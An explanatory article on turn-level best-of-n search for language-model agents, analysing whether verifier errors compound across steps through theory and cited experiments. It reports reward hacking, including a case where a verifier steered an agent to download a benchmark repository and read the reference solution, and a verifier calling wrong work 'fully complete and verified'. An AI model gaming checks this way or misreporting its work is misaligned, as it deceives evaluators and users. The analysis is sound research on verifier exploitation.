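# Do verifier errors compound when an AI agent runs a search at every step?

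## What does it mean to run a search at every step of an agent?

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in an environment over many steps and receives the result of each action before choosing the next. The environment can be a web browser, a database or a computer's command line. Most agents draw one action from the model at each step and carry it out. Some draw several and carry out only the one that a second model or a program picks as most promising. If the model can produce the right action but doesn't always do so on the first draw, the agent should then carry out good actions more often. But the second model or program makes mistakes, and the agent has to continue from their results.

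A turn is one action and the observation that follows it. A trajectory is the full sequence of turns in a run, and the horizon, T, is its number of turns. The generator is the model that proposes actions, and the base policy is how it behaves when nothing selects among its proposals. The verifier is the model or program that scores the candidates. The literature also calls it a selector, a critic or a process reward model, depending on how it is built. Its score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the correct, finished work the user wants. Best-of-n means sampling n candidates and keeping the one the verifier scores highest.

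*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) details a run that has all these parts. The task is to merge user data from three files with different formats and write a report of conflicts, which must label each value `source_a`, `source_b` or `source_c`. The generator is Qwen3.6-35B, a mid-sized open model, and the verifier is the stronger Kimi-K3. By turn 4, the agent has read the files and is about to write the merging script. The generator proposes eight shell commands. Six write a script with the correct labels, but only one of those six also runs it. Another writes and runs a script with the labels `a`, `b` and `c`, and the last writes a broken script. Kimi-K3 picks the command with the wrong labels, on the grounds that this command writes and tests the work in one step. Choosing among the eight at random would have given the correct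 labels three times in four.

### The loop, line by line

Stripped of engineering, the procedure is short:

```
history = instructions + task
repeat:
    candidates = n independent draws from generator(history)
    choice     = verifier(history, candidates)
    result     = environment.run(choice)
    history    = history + choice + result
until the agent submits, or runs out of time or context
final_check(environment)
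```

The generator's only input is the history, a plain-text record of the instructions, the task, and every command and output so far. The eight draws are independent, so they can be near-copies of one another, and the verifier can only choose among them.

The verifier then reads the history and the candidates. In Bhandari and colleagues' set-up, it sees each command but not the reasoning that the generator produced before it. *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of verifier. A listwise verifier reads all eight commands and picks one in a single call. A pointwise verifier scores each command separately, which takes eight calls. A pairwise verifier compares the commands two at a time, which takes 28 calls if it compares every pair. Strictly, only a verifier that produces scores fits the definition of best-of-n, but researchers use the name for all of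 them.

Suppose a run earns 1 if the finished work is correct and 0 otherwise. A perfect verifier would score a command by the probability that the run earns 1 if the agent executes that command now and the generator continues alone from there. In reinforcement learning, this probability is called the action value, Q(s, a), for action a in state s. In *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) used 80,000 recorded trajectories to train a critic to estimate it. Bhandari and colleagues instead ask an off-the-shelf model which candidate is most likely to make genuine progress. Both verifiers make a prediction by reading the command before it is executed.

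The environment doesn't change until the loop runs the chosen command. The loop then appends the command and its output to the history and discards the other seven candidates. At the next turn, the generator draws eight new candidates based on a history that includes the chosen command but none of the discarded ones. Kang and colleagues put the whole search between the model and the harness, the software that passes the model's commands to the machine. The harness receives one command per turn, as it would from an agent without search.

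### Blocks of text, turns and finished runs

Selection can act on smaller or larger pieces than a turn. In mathematics, a verifier often scores blocks of text, such as a line or a paragraph, while the generator is still writing the solution. Adding a block changes nothing outside the text, so the program can delete it and try another. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that early agents on text-only tasks could also go back by cutting off the end of the prompt. This makes it easy to run a tree search, which explores several continuations from intermediate states, expands those the verifier rates highest, and returns to an earlier branch when a later one scores poorly.

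Trajectory-level best-of-n is at the other end. It lets the agent finish n separate runs, then applies the verifier once to choose among the results. This selection cannot improve any action within a run, because every run has already finished. The method also needs n copies of the environment. A benchmark can provide these, but as Bhandari and colleagues note, an agent working on someone's own computer doesn't have n computers to use.

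Turn-level best-of-n, the loop above, needs only one environment and intervenes before each action, but it uses the verifier far more often. With Kimi-K3 choosing among eight candidates at each turn, the Qwen agent took 34 turns per attempt on average, which means 34 choices among about 270 candidates in total. Trajectory-level best-of-eight would have made one choice among eight. The verifier therefore has many more chances to make the errors it is prone to, and later candidates depend on each choice. The two methods can also be combined. Both Zainullina and colleagues and Kang and colleagues also select every action within several runs and then select among the finished runs.

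### Why a pick is usually final

The usual explanation for why agents don't use tree search to go back after a bad command is that the machine does not allow it. Zainullina and colleagues call an environment non-serializable if a program cannot save its state at an arbitrary moment and load it later, and if each action changes the state in place. The agent then cannot undo a command or copy the current state to try two different commands from it. Monte Carlo tree search, the best-known tree search method, needs to do both many times.

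Their example is Docker, the standard container for coding agents. A tool exists for freezing and restoring running processes, but it may not preserve shared memory or the channels between processes, and background processes may come back with new IDs and broken links to their parents. The alternative is to replay every command in a fresh container. This is slow when the commands include compiling and testing, and it may not reach the same state, because process scheduling, the clock and outside services vary between runs.

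That was the position in 2025, but it has become less absolute for the files and processes of a single machine. Dong and colleagues measured how long it takes to return to an earlier state in a tree search over software repairs. Replay took 14.2 seconds per return, and a search of thirty iterations goes back about 28 times, so it spends more than six minutes on replay. Their own system stores only what changed since the last save and restores a state in about 2 milliseconds, but it depends on a custom kernel module that many users cannot install. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes that obstacle with a container that clones itself while running, without administrator rights, on Linux, macOS and Windows. In a test with a chip-design program, cloning took about one second, compared with 86 seconds for saving and reloading. However, the agent has to work inside such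 a container from the start, and the widely used harnesses SWE-agent and OpenHands, which run on Docker, cannot clone a live session.

State on other people's machines is harder to roll back. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, describe an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Rolling back the sandbox deletes the report but leaves the changes in the database. To remedy this, they record a compensating action for each remote change, for instance by storing a row's old values before overwriting it. This works where the service offers a way to reverse the change, but some actions can't be reversed, such as sending an email that somebody has already read. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes the general point that an agent's context can always be rolled back, because it is only data, while the state of the world can be rolled back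 only in part, depending on the actions that produced it.

Tree search on agents is possible in a purpose-built sandbox, but most ordinary sandboxes don't support it, and for some actions no sandbox will help. The turn-level loop assumes an ordinary sandbox and treats every pick as final. The agent can still fix a bad edit with a later one if it notices the mistake.

### The inner verifier and the final check

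The verifier inside the loop is usually separate from the check that grades the finished work. The data-merging task comes from Terminal-Bench, a common benchmark for command-line agents. Each Terminal-Bench task has four parts, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026): a written instruction, a container to work in, a test suite and a reference solution. The test suite grades the state of the container after the agent finishes. The inner verifier, Kimi-K3, has to predict at every turn what would satisfy the task.

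In the data-merging run, the script that Kimi-K3 chose at turn 4 crashed, and the agent repaired it at turn 5. At turn 6 the agent checked its report, but only against its own labels, and everything passed. At turn 7 Kimi-K3 picked the one candidate that submitted the work, calling the task "fully complete and verified". The run failed because the final check did not find `source_a`. Both the script at turn 4 and the submission at turn 7 were false positives, meaning wrong candidates that the verifier accepted, but the agent was able to repair only the first. Without any selection, the same generator had passed this task in all four attempts.

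The final check is also a proxy. Anthropic's guidance on evaluating agents mentions a run that failed its evaluation as written although it had found a better solution for the user. The opposite failure is reward hacking, in which an agent passes the final check without doing the task. Bhandari and colleagues found one case in which the verifier led the agent to do this. At turn 21 of an ambiguous retrieval task, the verifier picked a command that tried to reach the benchmark's public code repository. Its stated reason was that the source code probably defined the expected answer. Over the next turns it kept picking commands that downloaded the repository and read the reference solution, and the run passed. This happened once in 1,870 passing runs with selection, so it shows how a verifier can cause reward hacking but is little evidence of how often that happens.

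### A mistake is not yet exploitation

A verifier's errors can be random or systematic, and the difference matters a great deal once a program selects on its scores. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines a useful measure, the selection error, as the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two texts of unequal true quality, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The study's texts are explanations of decisions, and an exact program computes the true reward of each. One of its verifiers had a selection error of 0.208 because it could not detect padding, and so preferred explanations that cited everything to explanations that cited the right things.

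Another verifier could have the same error of 0.208 but make mistakes that follow no pattern. The two would behave differently in a loop. The scattered mistakes would favour a long command at one turn and a short one at the next, while the blind spot for padding would favour padding every time the generator produces some. Exploitation is selection that raises the verifier's score through its errors rather than through better work. It can happen even if the generator isn't trying to deceive the verifier, because the generator's outputs vary and the loop keeps the ones that the verifier overrates.

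Exploitation can show up in the scores. Zainullina and colleagues plotted their critic's estimates over the course of successful and failed runs, and found that selecting actions by those estimates raised the average estimate for runs that went on to fail, which they call value hacking. A single turn rarely shows whether exploitation has occurred. Kimi-K3's choice of the wrong labels could be an oversight. It could also come from a standing preference for commands that write and run code in one go, since the verifiers favoured longer commands that chain several operations together across the whole experiment. That preference is often sound, but at turn 4 it would have outweighed the labels that the task had asked for.

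### Selection and control

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* (2019) divides optimization into selection and control, a distinction that fits this loop closely. A selection process compares options before it commits to one. It can try any of them and get direct feedback on how good each is, earlier trials don't change the quality of later ones, and only the final output counts. A control process gets a single path, so every decision affects both the result and the options that remain. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which uses its sensors to correct its course but can't retry its approach. He offers no formal definition and suspects that the distinction may be more between ways of analysing a system than between kinds of system. Both descriptions apply to a chess program, since each move in a real game is an act of control, but the program finds that move by selecting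 among many it has considered.

Turn-level best-of-n has the same structure. It selects among eight commands within each turn, and it controls across turns by acting once and adjusting to the result. But its selection is weaker than in Demski's pure case, because the verifier compares forecasts of what the commands will do without trying them. Demski says that a search inside a controller can do only as well as its model of the world, while the controller's success depends on the true consequences. Trajectory-level best-of-n is closer to pure selection because it compares runs that have actually happened, though the verifier may still misjudge them.

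Errors can also be corrected in the control half. The script at turn 4 had two faults. One made it crash, the environment reported the crash, and the agent fixed it a turn later. The other, the wrong labels, produced no error message. The labels became part of the history, the agent's own test copied them, and the verifier treated the passing test as proof. Much of the disagreement about step-by-step search is about whether errors are typically corrected, like the crash, or carried forward, like the labels. Does the harm from verifier errors grow with the number of turns, beyond what the same errors would do in a single choice? When each choice becomes the starting point for the next, do scattered mistakes become a consistent bias toward whatever the verifier overrates?

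## How does a single selection exploit a verifier's errors?

Suppose a verifier has no blind spots and its errors average out to zero. If it scores eight commands and the loop keeps the top one, that command's score will still be too high on average, because a command is more likely to come first when the verifier overrates it. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value.

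Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the same thing happens whenever people rank options by estimated value and take the top one, even if the estimates are unbiased. In one of their examples, three options are each worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The options are equally good, so only the estimate is wrong. In their simulations, the disappointment shrank as the options' true values moved apart, because an option that is clearly better than the rest can win without a lucky error. This pattern held after Smith and Winkler corrected the numbers in 2007.

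### Errors that follow a bell curve

When the candidates do differ in quality, a high score comes partly from true quality and partly from the verifier's error. The split is easy to calculate if quality and error are both normally distributed. Let true quality have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the error be independent of quality, with mean 0 and variance s². The score is their sum, so its variance is 1 + s².

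Write m_n for the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The best of n scores then averages m_n·√(1+s²). For normal variables, the expected quality of a candidate with score x is x/(1+s²), and the rest of its score is error. Putting these together gives the average result of one selection:

```
gain in true quality = m_n / √(1+s²)
gain in error        = s² · m_n / √(1+s²)
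```

For eight candidates, m_n is 1.424. For a thousand, it is 3.24.

| Candidates | Verifier error (s) | Gain in true quality | Gain in error | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.42 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 2.01 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.64 | 2.55 | 3.18 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.45 | 5.80 | 7.25 |

Error accounts for half of the apparent improvement when s = 1 and four fifths when s = 2. Yet the bottom two rows show that drawing more candidates still helps, even with the worse verifier. In this model, the apparent and true gains are both fixed multiples of m_n, which always rises with n. As n grows, the score therefore overstates the chosen candidate's quality by more, but that quality keeps improving.

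Zainullina and colleagues saw their critic's estimates rise on runs that went on to fail. Given this calculation, errors with no pattern would produce some of that rise too, so it is evidence that selection favored the critic's errors, but not that the critic had a particular weakness.

### When more selection makes the choice worse

True quality can fall only if the errors have a different shape. The errors above are light-tailed, which means that very large ones are extremely rare. Heavy-tailed errors are usually small too, but enormous ones are far more common than under a bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this difference can decide whether optimizing a flawed score works. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, optimization can raise true quality without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, the score can rise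 without limit while true quality stays near the base policy's average, because an extreme score then most likely comes from an ordinary candidate with a huge error.

Independent errors can only bring quality back to that average. Quality falls below it only if the verifier overrates candidates that are worse than average, though these can be very rare. For example, half of a generator's candidates might be correct, and the verifier might rank every correct one above every wrong one, except that one candidate in a thousand is wrong but gets the top score. Best-of-n succeeds if the draw contains at least one correct candidate and none of these overrated ones, which has probability 0.999ⁿ − 0.499ⁿ. The success rate rises from 50% with one candidate to 98.8% with eight, then falls to 90.5% with a hundred and 36.8% with a thousand. This verifier would look almost perfect on a random sample of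 candidates, but a large enough search will usually select one that it overrates.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives a general condition for the decline. If everything the generator could produce is ranked by score, the selected candidate tends to come from nearer the top of the ranking as n grows. More candidates therefore eventually help if true quality is still rising with score at the very top, and eventually hurt if it is falling there, however well the verifier ranks everything below. The paper also states a broader theorem, that the true quality of the selected candidate can change direction at most once as n grows. This is too strong, because it can change direction twice when quality rises, falls and rises again along the ranking.

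They tested the condition on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a score that matched true quality except in its top few percent, where they reversed the relationship. As the number of candidates grew, true quality rose at first and then fell. When the reversal covered only the top 5%, a more cautious selection rule began to beat plain best-of-n by about 10% at around 50 candidates. The trouble starts there because the best of 50 candidates falls in the reversed range 92% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for the best of eight.

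### Rise and fall in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as true quality. They trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences and used them as verifiers for best-of-n. As n increased, true quality rose and later fell. Overoptimization starts at the point where more selection lowers true quality while the verifier's score keeps rising.

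Their curve for best-of-n is

```
true quality = d · (α − β·d),   where d = √KL
```

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in nats how far selection has moved behaviour from the base policy. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n−1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the verifier, and the peak is at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000. They also pointed out that normally distributed errors alone could not explain the fall after the peak. Selection with verifiers trained on more data reached higher true quality and overoptimized less.

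These were GPT-3-era models, so the position of the peak is weak evidence about current verifiers. The scale in nats is still useful for comparing searches, since best-of-eight is only about 1.2 nats from the base policy and best-of-60,000 is about 10.

More recent work relates the useful amount of selection to how much the verifier has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the gain in true quality grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons in the verifier's training data and K is the KL divergence the selection may use. Once K exceeds log M, the verifier has no more information for further selection to use. Extra data raises this limit slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the maximum gain by about 41%. In experiments with verifiers of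 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the law explained 97 to 99% of the variation. Aouad and colleagues compare the process to choosing among normally distributed draws with noisy feedback, which is close to the bell-curve model above. Their law covers verifiers trained on comparisons, so it doesn't directly give a limit for an off-the-shelf model such as Kimi-K3.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved an upper bound on how far best-of-n can fall short of a good reference policy. The bound has two parts. The first shrinks roughly as C/n, where C measures coverage and is large when the base policy rarely produces the answers that the good policy would give. A larger C therefore requires a larger n. The second part grows with n, as ε·√n, where ε² is the verifier's average squared error on candidates from the base policy.

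The square root comes from a case in which all of the verifier's error falls on one kind of candidate, which the generator produces on average once in n draws. For the average squared error to be ε², the error on that candidate must be ε·√n, and n draws will probably include it. With eight candidates, this error is just under three times ε. With 8,192, it is about ninety times ε, unless the score's range limits it to less. Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n does lose this much in some cases, so no general guarantee can rule out overoptimization at large n. A real verifier's errors may be spread more evenly than in this worst case.

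In their experiments, accuracy depended heavily on the verifier. They drew 8,192 candidates per problem from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. When OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, chose among the candidates, accuracy was 5.6% below that of the generator alone. With three larger reward models, it was 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1% above. On MATH, a harder set of problems, even OASST, the weakest verifier, produced a small gain, though it was within the margin of error.

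The decline can begin much earlier. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used OASST to choose among answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks mostly outside mathematics, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

In one of their examples, the problem asks for the difference between Raymond's and David's laundry, and says that Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The answer that OASST ranked first out of a thousand was long and neatly numbered, but it took half of David's load instead of half of Sarah's and got 50 pounds instead of 100. On another problem, OASST ranked a short, correct answer 976th out of a thousand. The verifier's bias toward long explanations may be harmless among typical answers, but it caused harm once the search had hundreds of long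 wrong answers to choose from.

All these declines occurred with far more candidates than the eight an agent might consider at each turn, and the steepest came from a small and fairly old reward model. A strong verifier choosing among eight commands is unlikely to overoptimize unless the commands it overrates are common. But a single overrated command can still lead to a bad choice, as when Kimi-K3 picked a command with the wrong labels in the data-merging run.

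### Ranking candidates from the same state

With few candidates, a more likely problem is that selection achieves little. A verifier can look accurate in a standard test and still be poor at choosing among similar options. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers. Each prompt had four answers from closely related Llama models. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its choices with the dataset's reference scores.

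Among answers to the same prompt, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of only 0.27 with the reference. Across all answers to all prompts, the correlation was 0.47, which many developers would accept as a sign of a usable verifier. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its choices achieved 21% of the improvement that a perfect chooser would make over a random one.

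The two correlations differ because some prompts get better answers than others from every model. These differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's. A verifier that gives low scores to all four answers to a hard prompt will agree with the reference, but this doesn't help in choosing one of the four, because the choice depends only on how the scores differ within the prompt.

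Landesberg repeated the test with five verifiers on about 500 prompts:

| Verifier | Correlation across all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The last two columns nearly match, as the bell-curve model predicts. In that model, a verifier captures 1/√(1+s²) of the gain that a perfect verifier would, and this fraction is also the correlation between score and quality. Using the correlation to estimate the fraction captured is accurate to within six percentage points for all five verifiers, but it can fail badly. In a pilot that drew all four answers from one model, as an agent loop does, the correlation within a prompt was 0.29, but the choices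 captured only 2.2% of the possible gain. The pilot had just 24 prompts, so that figure is very uncertain.

GPT-5 had trouble in the main test partly because it used only about twenty different scores. Two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time, which left the choice to chance. Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly cut ties from 60% to 4% on a matched set of pairs and raised the captured gain from 21% to 61%. But when Landesberg had verifiers compare every pair among four answers, they did worse than when they scored each answer separately. The captured gain fell from 26% to 12% for GPT-4.1-mini and, on only 40 prompts, from 80% to 69% for GPT-5. Recalibrating the scores didn't help, because a correction that keeps the answers in the same order can't change which one comes first.

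A developer who tests a verifier on a mixture of good and terrible answers will overestimate how well it chooses among eight reasonable ones. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its captured gain from 21% to 67%, although it was no better at telling the good answers apart.

In an agent loop, the counterpart of a prompt is the state of the environment and the history so far. Researchers in reinforcement learning split the value of an action into two parts. The state value is the chance of success if the generator continues from the current state, and the advantage is how much a particular command raises or lowers that chance. All eight candidates at a turn share the same state value, so only their advantages matter to the choice. A critic can predict very well which runs will succeed, by recognizing easy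 tasks and hopeless situations, and still be poor at choosing among the eight commands. Testing that ability properly takes a lot of computation, because the tester has to return to the same state, try each command and let the generator finish many times.

The differences between such commands may also be small. In the bell-curve model, s is the verifier's error relative to the spread of true quality among the candidates. If that spread halves and the error stays the same, s goes from 1 to 2, and the gain from best-of-eight drops from 1.01 to 0.32 in units of the original spread. But choosing badly among nearly equal commands does little harm at that turn. If errors are unrelated to quality, even a useless verifier does no worse on average than picking a command at random. It does worse only if it favours commands below the generator's average, as Kimi-K3 did in the data-merging run.

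## Do errors add up, multiply or cancel over many steps?

Suppose an agent runs for 50 turns, and a verifier picks one of eight candidates at each turn. Each pick can favour the verifier's errors in the ways described above. Whether these errors compound over the run depends on what is measured. The chance of at least one bad pick rises towards 1, likelihoods multiply, and gains and losses in the success rate add. The calculations here assume the verifier's weaknesses stay the same at every turn, although earlier choices can change them in a real run.

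### The chance of at least one exploit

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the generator's candidates are exploits, meaning commands that the verifier always ranks first although they don't advance the task. Without selection, a 50-turn run contains at least one exploit with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. With best-of-eight, the agent carries out an exploit whenever one appears among the eight candidates, which happens at 7.7% of turns. The run now includes 400 candidates, so the probability that the agent carries out at least one exploit rises to 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or 98%.

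Trajectory-level best-of-eight gives the same 98% chance of an exploit in the chosen run, so that figure alone is not a case against selecting at every turn. Eight finished runs of 50 turns also contain 400 actions, and a verifier with this weakness would pick a run with an exploit over a clean one. But turn-level selection puts an average of 3.9 exploits in the chosen run, whereas trajectory-level selection puts in about 1.6, even if the verifier picks the run with the most.

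How much harm this does depends on whether the agent can recover. If every exploit is fatal, the chances of surviving each turn multiply, and only 1.8% of runs with turn-level selection survive. If the agent repairs nine in ten exploits in later turns, 32% of runs keep at least one unrepaired exploit, compared with 5% without selection. Run length also matters, and selection can shorten runs. In Bhandari and colleagues' experiments, the Qwen agent averaged 65 turns alone and 34 with Kimi-K3 choosing among eight candidates. At those lengths, the chance of at least one exploit would be 48% without selection and 94% with it.

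### Likelihoods multiply

Best-of-n can make any action at most n times as likely as under the base policy, however bad the verifier is. The verifier can only choose an action that the generator has drawn, and the chance that n draws include a given action is at most n times its chance on one draw. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact formula that leads to the same limit. If a share F of candidates score no higher than the action and a share F⁻ score strictly lower, best-of-n picks it with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ. For the exploits above, this is 1⁸ − 0.99⁸, which makes them 7.7 times as likely, close to the limit of eight.

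These factors multiply over a run. A trajectory's probability is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the environment's responses, and selection changes only the action probabilities. Selecting among n candidates at each of T turns can therefore make a trajectory up to nᵀ times as likely. With eight candidates and 50 turns, the limit is about 10⁴⁵, whereas choosing the best of eight whole trajectories can make a trajectory at most eight times as likely.

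This matters most for exploits that take several steps, such as when an agent downloaded a benchmark's repository and read the reference solution. If an exploit needs three particular commands in a row, each with a 1% chance, the generator alone produces the sequence once in a million attempts. With best-of-eight at each step and a verifier that always ranks those commands first, it happens about once in 2,200. For a run with an exploit at every one of its 50 turns, the probability rises from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to about 10⁻⁵⁶, which is still negligible.

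Selecting at every step also multiplies a verifier's preferences for good trajectories, which is the main attraction of the method. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of sampling from a better policy than the generator's. Suppose the better policy never makes any single step more than twice as likely as the generator does. Over 50 steps, it can still make a whole output 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as likely, so a method that judges only finished outputs may need about that many of them. If the verifier is accurate, a method that selects at each step needs a number of candidates that grows roughly in proportion to the output's length. The drawback is that the verifier's preferences for bad sequences multiply too.

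### KL divergence adds

KL divergence averages the logarithm of these likelihood ratios over the runs that selection produces. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the divergence of a whole run is the sum of the contributions from its turns. Beirami and colleagues prove this kind of result for a generator that writes text in blocks, with best-of-n choosing each block:

```
KL from the base policy ≤ (expected number of selections) × (ln n − (n−1)/n)
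```

The proof carries over to an agent because the environment responds to a given command the same way whether or not a verifier chose it. With eight candidates, each selection adds at most 1.2 nats, so 50 turns add at most about 60. A single best-of-n selection over finished runs could move that far only with about 4 × 10²⁶ runs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's best-of-n experiments stopped at about 10 nats, which turn-level best-of-eight could pass on its ninth turn.

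However, 60 nats is only an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues showed that ln n − (n−1)/n, which many researchers had treated as the exact divergence of a single best-of-n choice, can be much higher than the true value. In their example, a generator has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n picks the better one almost every time. This at most doubles that output's probability, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. With eight candidates the true value is 0.67 nats, and fifty such choices would add up to 33 nats instead of 60. An agent's commands rarely repeat word for word, but many of them do the same thing, so the divergence can be well below the bound when measured by what the commands do.

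KL divergence measures how much the agent's behaviour has changed, not whether it got worse. A verifier that always picked the command with the fewest vowels could shift the agent's behaviour by 1.2 nats per turn with little effect on its success. A perfect verifier would also shift the agent's behaviour, but the agent would succeed more often.

A total of 60 nats also doesn't mean that the search has found the verifier's worst errors. The verifier scores a best-of-eight choice above a fresh draw at most eight times in nine, so each turn selects from the upper part of an ordinary range of candidates. A single selection among 4 × 10²⁶ finished runs would reach the extreme tail, where a few hugely overrated candidates can decide the result. Gao and colleagues measured this single selection on a smaller scale, so their best-of-n curves don't predict what happens after 50 mild selections, even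 if the total in nats is the same.

### Gains and losses in the success rate

To find out whether selection helps or harms, one can keep a running account of the agent's prospects. At every point in a run, ask how likely the task is to succeed if the generator continues alone from there. At the start, this is the base policy's success rate. Each chosen action raises or lowers it by the action's advantage. The environment's response may raise or lower it again, but these changes average zero because the action's value already allows for them. When the run ends, the account stands at 1 or 0. Averaged over many runs, this gives:

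```
success rate with selection − success rate of the base policy
    = sum over turns of the average advantage of the chosen action
```

This is the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford proved in 2002. Each advantage is calculated as if the generator would continue without selection, even though selection continues in later turns. The averages are over the states that the agent reaches with selection.

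Bhandari and colleagues use the lemma to split each turn's contribution into a sampling gain and a selection error. The sampling gain is how much better the best of the n candidates is, on average, than a single draw. The selection error is how far the verifier's choice falls short of that best candidate. Selection raises the success rate if the gains exceed the errors on average over the states the agent visits, even if it doesn't help at every turn and the verifier doesn't find the best candidate.

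If the verifier's estimate of every action's value is within ε of the truth, selection can lower the success rate by at most 2εT over T turns. The verifier picks the candidate with the highest estimate. That action's true value can be up to ε below its estimate, and another candidate's can be up to ε above, so the pick is at most 2ε worse than the best candidate, and therefore at most 2ε worse than an average one. Adding this loss over T turns gives 2εT.

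For 50 turns and estimates within one percentage point, 2εT is 100 points, so the guarantee does not rule out complete failure. Losses can grow in proportion to length. Suppose a job has 50 separate parts, each worth two points out of 100, and the generator does each part correctly 74% of the time, so it averages 74 points without a verifier. Suppose also that a verifier scores every correct version of a part just over one point too low and every wrong version just over one point too high. The verifier then picks a wrong version whenever there is one. With eight candidates per part, a part succeeds only if all eight are correct, which happens 9% of the time, so the average score falls from 74 to 9.

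Such a verifier gets every close comparison backwards, which is about as unlucky as possible. The loss is also smaller when candidates usually differ by more than the verifier's errors. If one candidate is more than 2ε better than another, errors of at most ε can't reverse their order. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) makes this precise with a condition on how often the best actions are nearly tied. When near-ties are rare, the loss shrinks proportionally faster than the verifier's error. For example, suppose the gap between two candidates is uniformly distributed from 0 to 20 points, and the verifier's estimates are within one point. It can choose wrongly only when the gap is under two points, which happens at a tenth of turns, and the average gap in those turns is one point. The loss is therefore at most 0.1 points per turn, compared with the 2 points that the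 general bound allows.

The sum also includes the sampling gains from the same turns. If the average gain is 0.5 percentage points per turn and the average selection error is 0.4, then 50 turns of selection raise the success rate by five points. If the error is 0.6, they lower it by five. A longer run widens the gap between the total gain and the total error, so we can't tell from length alone whether selection helps. The gap can't keep growing, because a success rate has to stay between 0 and 100%. In very long tasks with a single pass or fail at the end, the net effect per turn must eventually get smaller.

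Experiments by Bhandari and colleagues show a net gain over fairly long runs. With eight candidates per turn, the Qwen agent's pass rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 47.5% to 55.2%, averaged over two verifiers. Runs lasted about 34 turns, so the gain was roughly a quarter of a point per turn. For K2-Horizon, a larger and stronger generator, the pass rate rose from 73.3% to 76.7%, or about a tenth of a point per turn. These figures give only the difference between gains and errors, so both could be tiny, or both could be large and nearly equal.

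### What older bounds compare

The bound of 2εT resembles a much older result in reinforcement learning, and the two are easy to confuse. In *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, Singh and Yee (1994) considered a program that always takes the action with the best estimated outcome. At the time, researchers worried that replacing exact tables of values with approximations might ruin performance. Singh and Yee showed that small errors in the values can't cause arbitrarily large losses. The chapter *Upper bounds on policy loss*, from a set of online notes, gives the usual form of the bound as

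```
loss compared with the optimal policy ≤ 2γε / (1 − γ)
```

Here γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and 1/(1−γ) acts as the horizon. With γ = 0.98, the effective horizon is 50 steps and the bound is 98ε, almost the same as the 100ε that 2εT gives for 50 turns. The bound is probably loose, according to the same notes.

The two bounds have similar numbers but use different baselines. Singh and Yee compare the program with the best possible policy, and their ε is the error in estimating what that policy could achieve. The bound for turn-level selection compares the agent with its own generator, and its ε is the error in estimating how well the generator would do from the current turn onward. An agent that picks from eight candidates may never see the optimal action, so a good verifier doesn't guarantee that it comes within 2εT of the best possible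 policy. The bound guarantees only that the agent won't do much worse than it would have without selection.

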